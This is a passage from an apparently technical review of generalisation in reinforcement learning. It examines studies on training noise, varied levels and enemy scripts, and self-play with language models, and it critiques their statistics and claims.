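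The published paper appears to contain a sign error. It defines the reward gap as the clean-trained agents' reward minus the noise-trained agents' reward, then reports that this gap rises with D, with correlations of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong. That would mean clean training did best when the two kinds of agent had explored differently, which is the reverse of the group comparison. In the earlier version, Bono and colleagues reported the same two correlations but subtracted the rewards in the opposite order, which is consistent with the group comparison.

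Even with the sign corrected, the correlations are modest. Squaring them suggests that D accounts for about 18% of the variation in the ranking of Pac-Man games and 7% in Pong. They also don't show that exploration caused the difference, since the amount of noise could affect both D and the rewards. A direct test would be to start the clean training games from random states, so that the agents practised everywhere, and check whether clean training still lost in the cases where it had lost before.

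### Longer training and neural networks

If clean training does better because agents need more samples to learn from noisy games, its advantage should shrink with more practice. Q-learning will eventually find the best policy for the noisy game if it keeps trying every action and its learning rate falls suitably over time. Clean-trained agents could then at most tie with agents trained on the noisy game. Bono and colleagues trained every agent for the same number of games, which may also have favoured clean training. If noise killed agents sooner, they had fewer moves to learn from.

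The use of tables also matters, because an agent that keeps a separate entry for every state has to visit a state to learn anything about it, whereas a neural network can apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. This might let a network average out noise more quickly, but it also allows kinds of overfitting that agents with tables can't show, such as depending on the colour of a ball. The earlier version's supplement includes reward curves for DQN, which uses a neural network, but only in Pac-Man. The published paper still lists deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, as an open question.

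No other team appears to have repeated the experiment in games. The closest comparison may be Deng and colleagues' StarCraft results. When tested against the mixed scripts, agents trained only on the default enemy did better than agents trained on the mixture in just 4 of 92 comparisons. This is roughly what we would expect from the cliff example, because changing an opponent's script often changes the best action.

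### Too little randomness and too much

*Evaluating Generalisation in General Video Game Playing* (Balla, Lucas and Perez-Liebana, 2020) found problems at both extremes. The study used GVGAI, a collection of simple arcade games with at least five levels each. The researchers trained three versions of A2C, an algorithm that learns a policy alongside an estimate of how well it is doing, on one or two levels of four games for 50 million frames per run. They then tested the policies on all five levels, numbered 0 to 4.

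The ranges below cover the three versions of the algorithm.

| Game and training levels | Wins on training levels | Wins on other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Command, 0 and 1 | 98–100% | 0–2%, leaving out level 4 |
| Aliens, 0 and 1 | 77–97% | 0–26% |
| Zelda, 0 and 1 | 0–5% | 0% |
| Zelda, 0 and 4 | 60–90% | 0% |
| Seaquest, 0 and 1 | 0–88% | 2–70% |
| Seaquest, 0 and 3 | 22–100% | 81–100% |

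Missile Command is deterministic, with every missile taking the shortest path to a city. The agents mastered their two training levels and failed on the others, except for level 4, which has more cities than missiles and is impossible to lose. Balla and colleagues concluded that the agents had memorised a sequence of moves. In Zelda, enemies wander at random, and training on levels 0 and 1 exposed the agents to three types of enemy that move at different speeds. None of the algorithms learned to win consistently, even on the training levels.

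Balla and colleagues inferred that randomness helps agents generalise but that too much prevents them from learning. Their results fit that idea but don't test it, because they never ran the same game with and without its randomness. Missile Command and Aliens differ in many ways besides randomness. The enemies in Zelda's level 0 also move at random, and agents could learn that level when it was paired with level 4, so the mixture of enemy types may have caused the trouble. Seaquest, which Balla and colleagues call highly random, produced the best results on new levels when they chose the training levels well.

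The averages also exclude some failed runs. The researchers trained each algorithm three times on each set of levels, but for two algorithms in Zelda (levels 0 and 4) and two in Seaquest (levels 0 and 3), they left out one run in which the agent failed to learn. Those failures are a sign that learning was unstable in the more random games.

### Noise in training computer-use agents

*ENVS* (2026) reports experiments outside games, on language-model agents that carry out tasks on a computer desktop. With an existing reinforcement learning method called ARPO, agents trained without noise completed 23.7% of 300 noisy tasks, and agents trained with noise completed 21.7%. The six-task difference could easily be chance. But on the tasks used for training, the noise-trained agent scored 62.8%, below the 66.3% the same model scored before training, so training with noise seems not to have helped.

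With the new method in the same paper, however, the agent trained with noise scored 29.0% on the noisy tasks and the agent trained without it scored 28.3%. Whether noise in training does harm evidently depends on the learning method as well as the task.

*Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) describes language-model agents that trained with ambiguous instructions and faulty tool feedback and improved on both noisy and clean tests. How the researchers added the noise made a large difference. On one measure, agents scored 21.5 with the full method, 16.0 when trained without noise, and 13.25 when trained with noise but without the controls on how it was added. The order was the same on the other three measures in that comparison.

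## Does varied training prepare a policy for unseen behaviour?

A policy that beats ten scripted opponents may have learned to watch an opponent and respond to it, or it may have learned a separate response to each of the ten. Both policies would score equally well in training, so telling them apart requires a test against an opponent that was not used in training. If more varied training only gives a policy more of these separate responses, designers have to anticipate every opponent it will meet. The earliest experiments on this question varied the levels of a game but not the behaviour of its characters.

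### More levels

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents in small mazes. According to *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the test mazes kept the training layout and only the starting positions were new, but the agents had memorised their training scenarios. As with Atari's idle starts, varying the starting position is therefore not a reliable guard against memorisation. *Rogue-Gym* (Kanagawa and Kaneko, 2019) reports that several of the usual methods for reducing overfitting also often failed in these experiments.

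Kanagawa and Kaneko built a test from Rogue, a game in which the player searches dungeons for gold and stairs to the next floor. A program generates each dungeon from a seed. They removed the enemies and items, so their results concern layouts only. They trained several versions of PPO on 10 dungeons and tested them on 1,000 others.

All six versions improved in the training dungeons. In new dungeons, four of them did better than random play at first, then got worse as training continued and ended up below it. With 20 training dungeons, ordinary PPO still declined in this way. With 40, it scored higher on new dungeons, and its score stayed flat during training. L2 regularisation, a standard method that penalises large network weights, gave the best results, which also improved with more dungeons.

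In one fairly easy test dungeon, ordinary PPO trained on 10 dungeons averaged 0.6 points, while PPO with L2 regularisation trained on 40 averaged 503.9. At the start there was gold above the player and a staircase to the right, but the first agent moved left with a probability of 85% and later got stuck in a passage. The second agent often reached deeper floors, although it too had only a 1% chance of going straight for the gold. Because the agents also differed in training method, we can't tell from this comparison how much the extra dungeons contributed.

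*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) found a high degree of overfitting in CoinRun and checked for it in two other games, one of them a set of random mazes. Kanagawa and Kaneko report that both the CoinRun study and the one by Zhang and colleagues found better generalisation with more training levels. Other remedies were less consistent. For example, batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, helped in CoinRun but made PPO worse in Rogue-Gym.

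However, the number of levels is a poor measure of variety. Kanagawa and Kaneko wrote an agent for CoinRun that chose at random between moving right and jumping right, and it finished about 62% of the levels because the coin is always to the right. A large set of scripted opponents could also provide little variety if many of the scripts differ only in ways that hardly affect how an agent should play.

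### More scripts

Kim and colleagues varied the enemy's behaviour in SMAX, a fast simulator of StarCraft-like battles. After MAPPO and QMIX policies trained against the default enemy alone had collapsed against altered strategies, the researchers trained policies on several configurations of the enemy, built from these settings:

| Part of the configuration | Options |
|---|---|
| Whether the enemy shoots | yes, no |
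| Which unit it attacks | closest, weakest, random |
| Persistence (presumably, whether it keeps to one target) | yes, no |
| How it moves | to the centre, towards the agents' units, at random |
| Which unit it targets when moving | closest, weakest, random |
| Distance between the teams at the start | short, medium, long |

An enemy that shoots can follow 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54 scripts. For an enemy that doesn't shoot, only the two movement settings matter, which adds 9 scripts. Combining the 63 scripts with three distances gives 189 configurations.

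Kim and colleagues trained policies on 3, 10 or 30 configurations and tested them on 3, 5 or 10 others. Each policy trained for 10 million steps, and the results cover five battles with eight runs of each. Each cell gives the percentage win rate on the training configurations, followed by the rate on the held-out ones.

| Method | 3 training configurations | 10 training configurations | 30 training configurations |
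|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 / 66.5 | 53.7 / 19.7 | 53.5 / 17.2 |
| QMIX | 63.7 / 61.5 | 58.3 / 16.8 | 52.2 / 23.4 |
| SHAQ | 2.5 / 1.8 | 22.0 / 15.0 | 33.3 / 24.6 |
| MAPPO with context inference | 83.3 / 75.2 | 56.4 / 27.0 | 53.6 / 18.2 |
| LEICA | 94.9 / 89.4 | 76.1 / 55.1 | 63.5 / 33.9 |
| LEICA, state divided by hand | 92.2 / 84.0 | 76.0 / 56.5 | 69.7 / 45.9 |

With ten training configurations, MAPPO and QMIX won a little under 60% of games against enemies they had trained on and a little under 20% against enemies they hadn't. They seem to have learned responses to specific enemies that don't extend to new ones.

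An algorithm can score worse than another in training yet generalise better. With 30 configurations, SHAQ, which learns to divide the credit for a result among the agents, had a win rate 20 percentage points lower than MAPPO's on the training set but 7 points higher on the held-out set. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* warned in 2019 that choosing algorithms by their training performance leads to the wrong choice for generalisation.

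### Unfamiliar or just harder?

The held-out enemies may have been harder to beat as well as unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues list every configuration, and a count shows that the two sets differ in ways that probably matter:

| Feature | 30 training configurations | 10 held-out configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy never shoots | 5 | 0 |
| Enemy moves at random | 11 | 1 |
| Enemy is persistent | 13 | 9 |
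| Teams start close together | 8 | 6 |

An enemy that never shoots should be easy to beat, and one that moves at random may be too. Half of the 30 training enemies have at least one of these weaknesses, and one has both. If MAPPO won every game against those 15, its overall training win rate of 53.5% would mean it won only 7% of games against the other 15. If it also always beat the one held-out enemy that moves at random, it would have won 8% of games against the remaining nine, leaving no gap between training and held-out enemies. The same calculation for the ten-configuration experiment shrinks the gap from 34 points to about 3.

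MAPPO probably didn't win all of those games, so this is an extreme case. But another experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that randomness greatly weakens the enemy. When they replaced 40% of the enemy's actions with random ones, MAPPO won 95.6% of games on the ten training configurations and 93.1% on the five held-out ones. An enemy that acts at random so often is easy to beat under any script, so the small gap doesn't show that MAPPO had learned a general skill.

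Researchers could separate unfamiliarity from difficulty by training a second set of MAPPO policies directly on the held-out configurations. If those policies also won only about 20% of games, the held-out enemies would be hard for MAPPO, whereas a win rate of 55% would make unfamiliarity the better explanation. LEICA won 55.1% of games against the five held-out enemies without training on them, so they are beatable. But LEICA also did much better than MAPPO in training, so its score doesn't show how well MAPPO could have learned to play against them.

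### Why identifying the opponent helped so little

If a policy fails because it can't identify which enemy it is facing, inferring this from the enemy's behaviour so far should help. MAPPO with context inference uses a separate network to compress the game's history into a short list of numbers called the context. The network learns to produce a context that helps predict what happens next, and the policy receives the context along with its ordinary observations.

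The two invented enemies from the earlier payoff table show how this can fail. A team trained against both can tell from a few shots whether to pull wounded units back or send them forward. If it then meets an enemy that shoots at random, the context may correctly show that this enemy is different, but the policy has never been rewarded for a good tactic in that context, so it has to extrapolate from its replies to the other two.

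Ordinary MAPPO had a memory, so it could already use the enemy's past behaviour. The extra network gave it a stronger incentive to do so. This raised the held-out win rate from 19.7% to 27.0% with ten training configurations, but only from 17.2% to 18.2% with thirty. Kim and colleagues conclude that a team needs to predict how its own moves will change the enemy's next actions, as well as identify which enemy it is facing. The win rates fit this explanation, but they don't measure how accurately the network identified each enemy, so poor identification may be part of the problem.

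### Rewarding moves that affect the enemy

The LEICA method gives agents a bonus for changing the parts of the game that influence the enemy's later behaviour. It first divides the state into variables that the team's actions change immediately, such as its own units' positions and the enemy's health, and variables that the enemy mainly controls, such as enemy positions and the health of the team's units. Researchers can make this division by hand, or LEICA can estimate it during the first tenth of training by predicting how the next state would differ if one agent had acted differently.

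LEICA then learns to predict the enemy-controlled numbers one step ahead. It uses this prediction to calculate how much a small change in each team-controlled number would alter the enemy's next response. If moving a unit slightly to the left would draw several enemies towards it, that unit's position has a large influence. LEICA gives each number j a weight w_j, which combines this influence with an estimate of how much the number matters for the team's success. The weights depend mostly on influence early in training and mostly on importance for success later.

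The bonus for an action is

Σ_j w_j (size of the change in j after this action − average size of the change in j),

where the average covers all the actions the agent could have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each one. Suppose an agent is equally likely to stay still or move 2 units, and the weight on its position is 0.3. The average change is 1, so moving earns 0.3 × (2 − 1) = 0.3 and staying still earns −0.3. LEICA multiplies the bonus by a small constant, 0.03 in the main settings, and adds it to the ordinary reward.

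The bonus formula measures the size of a change but not whether it helps the agent. An agent could get the same bonus for luring the enemy into a trap as for walking into one. The bonus encourages agents to try moves that the enemy will react to, but they can learn which reactions are useful only from the ordinary reward.

LEICA beat every other method on training and held-out configurations at all three sizes. Averaged over the three sizes, it raised MAPPO's held-out win rate from 34.5% to 59.5%. An experiment with ten training configurations and the hand-made division suggests that most of the improvement came from the bonus. The full method won 56.5% of held-out games, compared with 28.1% when Kim and colleagues removed the bonus but kept the context, and 19.7% for MAPPO. When they moved half of the numbers into the wrong group, the win rate fell to 22.7%.

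With 30 training configurations, LEICA won 63.5% of games against familiar enemies but only 33.9% against held-out enemies, even though these were built from settings it had already seen in training. Dividing the state by hand raised the held-out win rate to 45.9%, but this requires someone who knows the game well.

### Opponents that learned their tactics

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested their method, SLICR, against opponents that had mostly learned to play before the experiment and then stopped learning. SLICR summarises the history of play in a short list of numbers. It trains this summary to reproduce the opponents' observations and actions and to predict their next five actions. SLICR's reward comes from a logical formula that describes the goal. For example, the goal might be that for every strategy the enemies might use, the team should have a reply that eliminates them.

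In three SMAC-Hard battles, standard learning algorithms or StarCraft's built-in AI controlled the enemy teams. Here are SLICR's median win rates over ten runs.

| Battle | Opponents in training | Held-out opponents | Training opponents beaten | Held-out opponents beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 2 VDN teams, 3 QMIX teams | 5 QTRAN teams | 99% | 89% |
| 2s3z | 2 VDN teams, built-in AI at level 8 | 2 QMIX teams, built-in AI at level 10 | 98% | 98% |
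| 3s_vs_3z | 3 VDN teams, 2 QMIX teams | 5 QTRAN teams | 100% | 86% |

These gaps are much smaller than those in SMAX, but the battles are also easier, since the agents faced a larger army in all five SMAX battles. The built-in AI may also not have been very different at level 10. Michalski and colleagues found that the difficulty level changed nothing in three of the original SMAC battles, though this may not hold on SMAC-Hard's converted maps.

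SLICR did far better than LIAM, an earlier method that also models the opponent. In 3s_vs_3z, LIAM rarely beat the held-out teams. Part of the difference comes from SLICR's logical formula, since LIAM learned from the game's usual reward. When Rafieioskouei and colleagues gave SLICR an ordinary reward in the same battle, its win rate against the held-out teams was up to 35 percentage points lower.

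SLICR was also trained without the summary of the opponent, to find one strategy that works against everyone. This version won 87%, 92% and 87% of held-out games in the three battles, about as many as the full method in two of them. High scores in these battles therefore don't show that a policy has learned to adapt to its opponent, since a good all-purpose strategy can do nearly as well.

Football gives stronger evidence of adaptation. An attacker starts near midfield with the ball and tries to score against five defenders and a goalkeeper. SLICR trained against ten teams that defended deep, defended further forward, or pressed the ball. The ten held-out teams were produced by a different learning algorithm, and three of them used a zonal defence, in which each player guards an area. Results are in goals per 100 attempts.

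| Starting position of the defenders | Version of SLICR | Training teams | Held-out teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five behind the attacker | with opponent summary | 47 | 37 |
| All five behind the attacker | without it | 12 | 14 |
| Two between the attacker and the goal | with opponent summary | 40 | 44 |
| Two between the attacker and the goal | without it | 24 | 12 |

Here the summary made a large difference, and it still helped against teams the attacker had never faced. The policy therefore probably learned more than a separate reply to each training team. However, seven of the ten held-out teams used styles of defence that appeared in training, and the scores combine all ten. The attacker could have done well against those seven and badly against the other three, which used zonal defences.

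### New mixtures and new behaviour

An opponent can be new because it combines familiar behaviours in a new way, or because it does something that no training opponent did. Every setting in Kim and colleagues' held-out configurations also appears somewhere in the corresponding training set, so their experiments test only new combinations. With ten training configurations, each held-out configuration differs from the closest training configuration in two settings. With thirty, seven of the ten held-out configurations differ from a training configuration in only one setting. MAPPO still won only 17.2% of those games.

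Rafieioskouei and colleagues' experiments include both new combinations of familiar behaviour and behaviour absent from training. In one game, a prey animal meets three predators, and some held-out teams are new combinations of predators from training. Another set includes predators that spread out, a style absent from training. The zonal football teams also play in a style that was not used in training. The QTRAN teams in SMAC-Hard are harder to classify, because a different learning algorithm may still produce the same tactics.

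A measure of how differently two opponents behave would make such tests easier to compare. One option is to take the positions that occur in play and average

½ Σ_b |σ(b|s) − σ′(b|s)|,

where σ and σ′ are the opponents' rules. The result is 0 if they always choose each move with the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same move. For the RandomGhost and the FollowingGhost in the earlier Pac-Man example, the difference is ½(|0.5 − 0.8| + |0.5 − 0.2|) = 0.3. Researchers could then plot a policy's win rate against each held-out opponent's distance from its nearest match in training.

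### How the gap should change with more scripts

The SMAX results can't isolate the effect of adding scripts, because the held-out configurations also changed at each size and the total amount of training stayed fixed. MAPPO's gap grew from 9 points to 34 and then 36 as the number of scripts increased, but the training per configuration fell from about 3.3 million steps with 3 configurations to about 330,000 with 30.

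A cleaner experiment would use the same held-out opponents throughout and add scripts to the training set in stages, training the policy at each stage until it stopped improving. Some held-out opponents would combine behaviours seen in training in new ways, and others would use a behaviour absent from training. In SMAX, researchers could exclude every enemy that attacks the weakest unit, which would set aside 54 of the 189 configurations and leave 135 for training and for testing new mixtures. They would have to decide separately whether enemies could still move towards the weakest unit.

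If a policy learns a general skill from varied training, its win rate against the excluded enemies should rise as the training set grows, and approach the win rate of policies trained directly on those enemies. If it learns only to handle a longer list of specific behaviours, it should improve mainly against new mixtures, because more of them will resemble something in training. A second series of experiments could keep the number of scripts constant and vary how similar they are, which would show whether their number or their diversity matters more.

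Kim and colleagues may already have data for a small part of this. The ten training configurations in their smaller experiment are all among the thirty in the larger one, and the smaller experiment's five held-out configurations are all among the larger one's ten. After training on ten configurations, MAPPO won 19.7% of games on those five. The published result after training on thirty is a 17.2% average over all ten held-out configurations, so MAPPO's win rate on the same five could be anything from 0 to about 34%.

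## Do learning opponents prevent overfitting better than scripted ones?

The enemies in those experiments followed the same rules however often they lost, so a policy that found a weakness could exploit it until training ended. In self-play, a policy trains against copies or past versions of itself. If one copy starts winning with a trick, the other loses reward, so its training favours learning a defence. Supporters of self-play therefore expect it to remove the fixed weaknesses that a policy might otherwise depend on.

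Self-play also keeps the games close, because a policy is always evenly matched against a copy of itself. A strong script may beat a beginner every time, and a weak one soon stops being a challenge. A policy learns by comparing good results with bad ones, which it can't do if every game ends the same way. If it wins a fraction p of its games and never draws, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.05 when p is 0.95, and zero when the policy always wins or always loses.

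### How two learners can specialise against each other

One objection to self-play is that it rewards a policy only for beating its current opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player always chooses rock, its opponent will learn to choose paper. The first player then learns scissors, the second learns rock, and so on. Each change is the right response to the current opponent, but the players can repeat this cycle forever, and an outsider who knows a player's current choice can beat that player every time.

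As two learners improve together, they can also stop reaching the positions that a weaker opponent's mistakes would create, so they get no practice in them. Raghu and colleagues' networks had a similar problem. After training against a perfect attacker, they played worse against a weak one. Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, warn that policies that learn together may overfit to each other's behaviour and then play badly with or against anyone else.

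Neither problem shows up in the score between the two players, because a 50% win rate means they are evenly matched, whether they play well or badly.

### Language models that play themselves

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. They trained language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a miniature form of poker) and Simple Negotiation, in which players trade resources. In self-play, one model played both sides, and its prompt specified which player it was. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

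Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtracted it from the result. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win worth 1 counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and their scores on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%, so self-play can evidently fail even when the opponent is always evenly matched.

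The fixed opponents were a player that moved at random and two other language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player led to collapse. Training against Mistral or Gemini helped at first and then levelled off, while self-play kept improving the model's reasoning for longer. Liu and colleagues concluded that the fixed-opponent models had learned to exploit static strategies, and they offered these win rates as evidence:

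| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its own copy from 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The rise in win rate against Gemini is weak evidence that the model learned to exploit Gemini, because a model that was getting better at the games would also win more often. Telling the two explanations apart would require a third opponent, against which general skill should still help but tricks that work on Gemini should not.

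The self-play column is just as ambiguous. The three figures for the model's win rate against its copy from 16 steps earlier average 51.6%. If the model always had that edge, and the edges added up as chess ratings assume, the model at step 384 would beat the one at step 16 in about 80% of games. But the edges wouldn't add up if the strategies formed a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. It would also take about 4,000 games to distinguish an edge that small from chance with reasonable confidence.

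Games against Gemini-2.0-Flash are more informative, because the self-play models never trained against it. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of these games at tic-tac-toe, 21.5% at Kuhn Poker and 15.6% at Simple Negotiation. After self-play on all three games, it won 54.3%, 53.9% and 33.2%, so self-play helped it against an unfamiliar opponent.

Part of the improvement may have come from learning to make legal moves in the right format rather than from better strategy, since the untrained model did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and poker. An instruction-tuned model, which had learned to follow requests but hadn't trained on the games, won 52.7%, 48.5% and 46.2%.

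Liu and colleagues mainly studied reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, rose from 34.0 to 44.5. It reached only 39.7 when it learned by imitating 25,000 winning games from a larger model. The gains varied widely, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only from 23.9 to 25.9.

A maths test has no opponent, so these scores can't show directly whether a model overfitted to one. The model that trained against Gemini may also have fallen behind because it won none of its early games, which would have given it few good results to compare with the bad ones. The early losses can't easily explain why its progress levelled off later, because a 62.5% win rate gives almost as much variance in results as a 50% win rate. Exploitation of a static opponent remains a plausible cause of the plateau.

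### What the follow-up found

An improving opponent doesn't stop a model from learning habits that are useful in only one game. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that wins at poker by reasoning that a king beats a queen. SPIRAL gives this model the same reward as one that wins by listing the possible cases and calculating the expected value of each, a method that also works outside poker.

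Feng and colleagues kept SPIRAL's games and its self-play but had GPT-4 grade the model's reasoning. One grade, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how general the reasoning is. The other, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it develops sensibly from turn to turn. If A is the result of the game after SPIRAL's correction for role, the training signal is

A·φ + 0.2ψ.

A win with A = 0.6 is worth 0.8 if both grades are perfect and −0.2 if both are as low as possible, so training can discourage a win that came from poor reasoning. Because φ also multiplies losses, a loss oddly counts against the model in full when its reasoning is very general, but hardly counts when its reasoning is purely game-specific.

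Feng and colleagues also ran SPIRAL themselves. The table compares their results with the original ones, all for Qwen3-4B-Base. The averages in their three columns are calculated from their published scores on the same eight tests.

| Test | Untrained (Liu) | SPIRAL (Liu) | Untrained (Feng) | SPIRAL (Feng) | Stratagem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.4 | 78.2 | 65.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 |
| AIME24 | 9.6 | 19.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
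| AIME25 | 6.2 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.3 | 41.8 | 33.3 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| AMC-23 | 42.4 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 |
| Minerva Math | 29.4 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 40.1 | 30.6 | 36.4 | 38.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 58.5 | 47.2 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.5 | 33.1 | 37.5 | 43.3 |

SPIRAL gained 10.5 points in the original experiment and 4.4 in the repeat. On AMC-23, a maths competition, it did worse than the untrained model, but probably by only two questions out of 40, since the scores move in steps of 2.5 points. The repeat may also have involved much less training. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours per training run, compared with about 200 on faster chips in the original. Their test procedure must have differed too, since the untrained model scored 65.8 on MATH500 in one paper and 73.4 in the other.

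Stratagem beat self-play alone by 5.8 points under Feng and colleagues' conditions, but its average is slightly below the one Liu and colleagues published for SPIRAL. In three games new to both Stratagem and SPIRAL, Stratagem also did better against Gemini-2.0-Flash. In Snake, for example, its win rate was 0.35, compared with 0.15 for SPIRAL, a difference of about two wins over the ten matches played per game.

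Five people graded the generality of the models' reasoning in the games without knowing which model had produced it. On average, they gave the untrained model 2.48 out of 5, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. Self-play alone therefore seems to have made the reasoning more general, and rewarding generality seems to have increased it further. A learning opponent varies its play, but the rules and scoring stay the same in every game, so a model can still overfit to those.

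### A collapse that the self-play score missed

The clearest reported case of two learners specialising against each other is in Singh's (2026) *Territory Paint Wars*. In the game, two players move around a ten-by-ten grid and paint each square they visit. Instead of moving, a player can lock its current square so that the opponent can't repaint it. Whoever holds more squares after 250 steps wins. Singh trained two separate PPO agents against each other and regularly tested one of them against a player that acted at random.

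After 8,000 games, the agent beat the random player 73.5% of the time. After 12,000, it won only 21.6% of the time, far less often than a second random player would have. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so a researcher who watched only that number would have missed the decline.

As a remedy, Singh replaced the partner with the random player in 20% of training games. After 12,000 training games, agents from ten runs with this change won an average of 77.1% of games against the random player, with individual runs ranging from 55.7% to 93.9%.

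The evidence for the collapse comes from a single run without mixing. None of the ten runs with mixing did nearly as badly, and the one with the same random seed won 93.9%, so mixing probably helped. But Singh's statistical test treats 21.6% as the known result of training without mixing, although other such runs might have collapsed less or not at all.

The test opponent is the same random player that Singh mixed into training. Playing about 2,400 games against it should make an agent better at beating random players, and the 77.1% score doesn't show how the agent would do against anyone else.

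Two further runs, which kept the mixing but each removed one other part of the method, raise doubts about the explanation. In one, Singh removed the technique that gives early moves proper credit for the final result, and the agent won 9.6% of games against the random player. In the other, Singh didn't put the network's inputs on a common scale, and the agent won 12.6%, although at one point it had been beating its partner in 97% to 100% of recent games. Singh attributes the second failure to the same overfitting. But both agents had met the random player in a fifth of their training games, so it can't have been unfamiliar. Something else can make an agent lose to a random player in this game, and it may have contributed to the original collapse.

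### Was it an equilibrium?

Singh describes the two specialised policies as having reached a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The 21.6% figure provides a check on this claim.

Let s(x,y) be the average score of strategy x against strategy y, with 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The two scores in a game always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum. It is also symmetric, because the players have the same moves and start in mirror-image positions, so any strategy scores ½ against itself. If x\* and y\* are an equilibrium, then for any other opponent y,

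s(x\*,y) ≥ s(x\*,y\*) ≥ s(y\*,y\*) = ½.

The first step holds because y\* is already the opponent's best reply to x\*, so the opponent can't reduce the first player's score by switching to y. The second step holds because the first player could score ½ by copying y\*. In an equilibrium, no switch can improve its score, so it must already score at least ½.

An equilibrium strategy therefore scores at least 50% on average against any opponent, including a random player. Ties made up less than 2% of games, so the collapsed agent scored at most about 22.6% with ties counted as half. The pair had therefore not reached an equilibrium of the game scored by wins and losses.

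However, the agents weren't trained purely to win. They received 0.1 for each square gained, 0.5 for each new lock, and 1 for winning or −1 for losing. Four extra locks were worth as much as the difference between winning and losing, and an agent typically collected between 5 and 30 points in a game. One player's lock bonus doesn't reduce the other's reward, so this game isn't zero-sum, and the first step of the argument fails. An opponent that changes its strategy may lose some of its own reward and still reduce the first player's.

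The pair could therefore have been in equilibrium for the reward while still losing badly when measured by win rate. To test for this equilibrium, a researcher could freeze one agent, train a new policy against it, and check whether the new policy earns more reward than the old partner did, then repeat the test with the roles reversed. The steady 50% in self-play isn't enough to show equilibrium, since two players going round the rock-paper-scissors loop would also average 50%.

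The guarantee is still the best theoretical argument for self-play. If training does reach an equilibrium in a symmetric, two-player, zero-sum game, no opponent can beat the resulting policy on average, however unfamiliar it is. Training against one script gives no such guarantee, however long it runs. But the guarantee is only against losing on average, and an equilibrium policy may not take full advantage of a weak opponent. For example, choosing rock, paper and scissors at random is an equilibrium strategy, and it scores 50% against someone who always plays rock, whereas always playing paper would score 100%.

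### Past opponents and leagues

Sampling past opponents helps stop a learner from cycling through the same strategies. The learner saves copies of itself as it trains and plays some of its games against them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if a third of the saved copies always play rock, a third always play paper and a third always play scissors, no move wins more often than it loses, so the learner has no reason to resume the cycle. It also keeps practising against tactics that its current opponent has abandoned.

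Singh names two versions of this idea. Fictitious self-play samples opponents from the learner's past versions. A prioritised form, which DeepMind used in its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, more often chooses the ones the learner finds hardest to beat. Both require storage for the copies and a rule for choosing among them, and the learner spends some of its training on opponents weaker than itself. Because these opponents are all past versions of the learner, it also gets no practice defending against attacks that none of them tried.

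League training tackles these shared blind spots by training several agents at once. AlphaStar's league included agents whose purpose was to find weaknesses in the main agents and new ways to beat them. The drawback is that each additional agent needs its own training. Even then, as Singh notes, agents that train against a fixed pool can lose to strategies outside it.

Mixing in a random player takes far fewer computing resources because it needs no saved copies or extra networks. It gives the learner practice in the disorderly positions that two skilled players avoid, but a random player will rarely carry out a plan, so it can't teach the learner to stop one. The share of games played against a random player also seems to matter. Liu and colleagues' models collapsed when a random player was their only opponent, while Singh's agents benefited when a fifth of their games were against one,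 though the two studies used very different games and learners.

### Q-Mixing

A large pool creates another difficulty, which Deng and colleagues met when QMIX and MAPPO learned to beat either of two StarCraft scripts but won less than 40% of games against a random mixture of them. Q-Mixing, the method that Smith and colleagues introduced, avoids this interference by learning about each opponent separately. For every known opponent k, the agent learns Q_k(s,a), its expected future reward for taking action a in state s against that opponent. During play, it combines these values:

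Q(s,a) = Σ_k ψ_k Q_k(s,a),

where ψ_k is its estimate of the probability that it is facing opponent k.

With the invented win rates from the earlier StarCraft example, if the two enemies are equally likely, the combined values are 60 for dropping back, 60 for stepping forward and 90 for waiting, so the agent waits. If it becomes 95% sure that it faces the enemy that shoots the nearest unit, the values are 96, 24 and 90, so it drops back.

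The formula is exact for a single decision like this, but only approximate in a longer game. Each Q_k is calculated as if the agent knew it was facing opponent k and would go on to play its best reply. The average therefore assigns no extra value to a move whose only benefit is to reveal who the opponent is.

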